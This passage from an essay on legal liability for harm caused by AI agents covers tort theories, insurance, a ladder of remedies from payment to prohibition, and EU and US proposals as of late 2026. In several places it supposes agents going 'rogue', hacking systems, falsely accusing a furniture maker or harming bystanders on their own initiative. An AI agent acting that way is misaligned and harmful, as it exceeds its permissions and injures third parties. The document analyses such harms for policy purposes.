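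Fletcher's theory does not support the additional $980 million. The victim of the smaller accident is entitled to compensation for what she lost, but the extra money has nothing to do with her security. The argument for awarding it is that it reduces expected harm, which makes it a way of preventing disasters through a lawsuit.

### Insurance and what insurers will cover

Weil would also make developers carry liability insurance. A $20 billion policy would let victims of the disaster collect about $22 billion instead of $2 billion, which is still less than a quarter of the loss. The insurer would have to charge at least $2 million a year for the added risk. If it charged less to developers with good safeguards, they would have another reason to install them. If the law required a policy large enough for the worst case and no insurer would sell one, the requirement would amount to a ban, and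 insurers would be deciding who could operate.

Logue supports no-fault liability for physical harm from AI under three conditions:

- The company is the party best placed to reduce the risk that will also respond to incentives.
- Consumers will not respond, partly because their health and disability insurers don't charge more for using risky AI products.
- The remaining accidents are separate enough from one another for the company to insure against them.

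Driverless taxi crashes probably meet these conditions. Logue would handle such injuries through a federal scheme like workers' compensation, with fixed benefit schedules and no right to sue under state law. An injured pedestrian would be more likely to receive some compensation but might receive less than a jury would award.

Logue rejects this approach for financial advice because a market crash hits every client at once and nobody can insure against it. The same reasoning counts against relying on insurance when thousands of agents share a flaw and fail at once, even if the harm is physical.

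Geistfeld draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that people have their own insurance. According to Robinette, a tort scholar who reposted the abstract of *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld argues that a company's liability insurance often pays for injuries that the victim's health insurance already covers. Consumers pay for both, because the company adds the cost of its policy to its prices. If strict liability gave each consumer $20 worth of extra safety a year but raised their insurance costs by $30, it would leave them $10 worse off.

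Geistfeld's argument is a good reason not to assume that wider liability always helps victims, but it applies less well to bystanders. A walker who never takes a taxi gets the protection without paying the higher fares. A furniture maker may well have no insurance that covers a false accusation, in which case liability would not duplicate existing cover. The argument is strongest for users, and for bystanders who are also customers of the same kind of service.

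### From payment to prohibition

Each remedy in the table restricts an operator more than the one above it and needs a stronger argument.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main argument for it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment after harm | Money can repair the loss and the operator can afford it | Fletcher on equal security, Keating on benefits and burdens |
| Compulsory insurance | The loss could exceed the operator's assets but not an insurer's | Expected harm, and fairness to victims who would otherwise collect nothing |
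| Restricted permissions | A few kinds of action cause most of the danger | Hansson's fair system, the Hand formula |
| Testing before release | The harm could be grave and nobody knows how likely it is | Keating on precaution |
| Prohibition | No available safeguard makes the risk acceptable | Contractualism, and total expected harm when payment is impossible |

Restricting an agent's permissions, for instance by requiring a person to approve its messages about debts, is usually a mild remedy because the agent can continue the rest of its work. There is a case for it even when the harm isn't grave, as long as the restriction causes less loss than it prevents or the exposed person gets nothing from the unrestricted version.

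Requiring tests before release is more severe because it delays every use of an agent, including harmless ones. Keating's view justifies that delay for an agent that might kill people, but the delay would be excessive for one that could at worst annoy a few suppliers. A regulator also has to know what a pass proves, and current tests leave much of the risk to bystanders unmeasured.

The case for a ban has to outweigh the complaints of everyone who would lose the agent, so a narrow ban is easiest to defend. For example, the law could forbid developers from running hacking tests with reduced safeguards on machines from which agents could reach the internet. Developers would lose little, because they can learn much the same thing on disconnected machines, and companies like Hugging Face would be safer. Banning every agent with hacking skills would be much harder to justify, because the same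 skills are also used to repair security flaws. It would require evidence that no permissions and precautions could make such agents safe enough, or that the remaining risk was of a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.

### Where lawmakers stand in December 2026

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon make payment easier to obtain. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of carelessness. Member states have until December 9 to write it into national law. The directive originally covered products released "after 9 December 2026", but the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", so products released on the 9th are also covered.

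The directive lets people, but not companies, claim for death, injury, damage to property unless they use it only for work, and the loss of data that isn't for professional use. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a firm selling an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for money they lose. A pedestrian hit by a defective driverless taxi could therefore claim, but Hugging Face and the furniture maker could not. The directive also exempts free software supplied outside any commercial activity, so it would not make the volunteer who repaired a program at her own expense pay for an outage.

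The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped victims prove fault. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for a new attempt. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that lawmakers were split over reviving such rules.

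The White House prefers lawsuits to regulation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new rules. On October 9, the administration's new AI task force also warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but did not say what would happen if they didn't.

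This policy relies on payment, the first remedy in the table, but existing law may not provide even that. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

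Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill on October 1. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, the AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the hacking statute to make operators criminally and civilly liable if they know that their agents will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill as introduced, but *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) describes it as planned.

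The bill resembles negligence law more than the reciprocity test, because a developer that took reasonable precautions would owe nothing. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act comes closer to Fletcher's view. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. LaCasse reports that at a Senate hearing on September 30, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm recommended strict liability for developers and operators, but only when an AI-related cyberattack kills or seriously injures someone.

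An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a foreign developer could not deploy any AI system in the United States until it named a representative to receive legal papers. This ban is meant to protect the right to payment, because a victim can't easily collect from a company she can't sue.

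Other proposals would impose conditions. The law firm DWT (2026) describes a Senate bill, S. 5051, under which a federal standards agency would identify or develop standards for limiting and withdrawing agents' permissions and for keeping verifiable records of what agents do. Those records would help bystanders, who have none of their own, but the firm lists liability for an agent's mistakes as an open question. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Department of Energy set up a program to test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control.

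Senate negotiators have gone furthest by considering a power to ban. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that their draft would require developers to design products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Developers could challenge a decision in federal court. The draft would apply only to the most advanced models and would override state AI laws. Limiting the power to catastrophic risks fits the argument for prohibition well, since nobody could pay for such harms. But the negotiators had published no text, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

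None of these American proposals had become law by early December, and any not passed before the new Congress convenes in January will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in November. EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) says they plan to require independent testing of advanced AI and may clarify when companies are liable for harm, but it names no specific bill.
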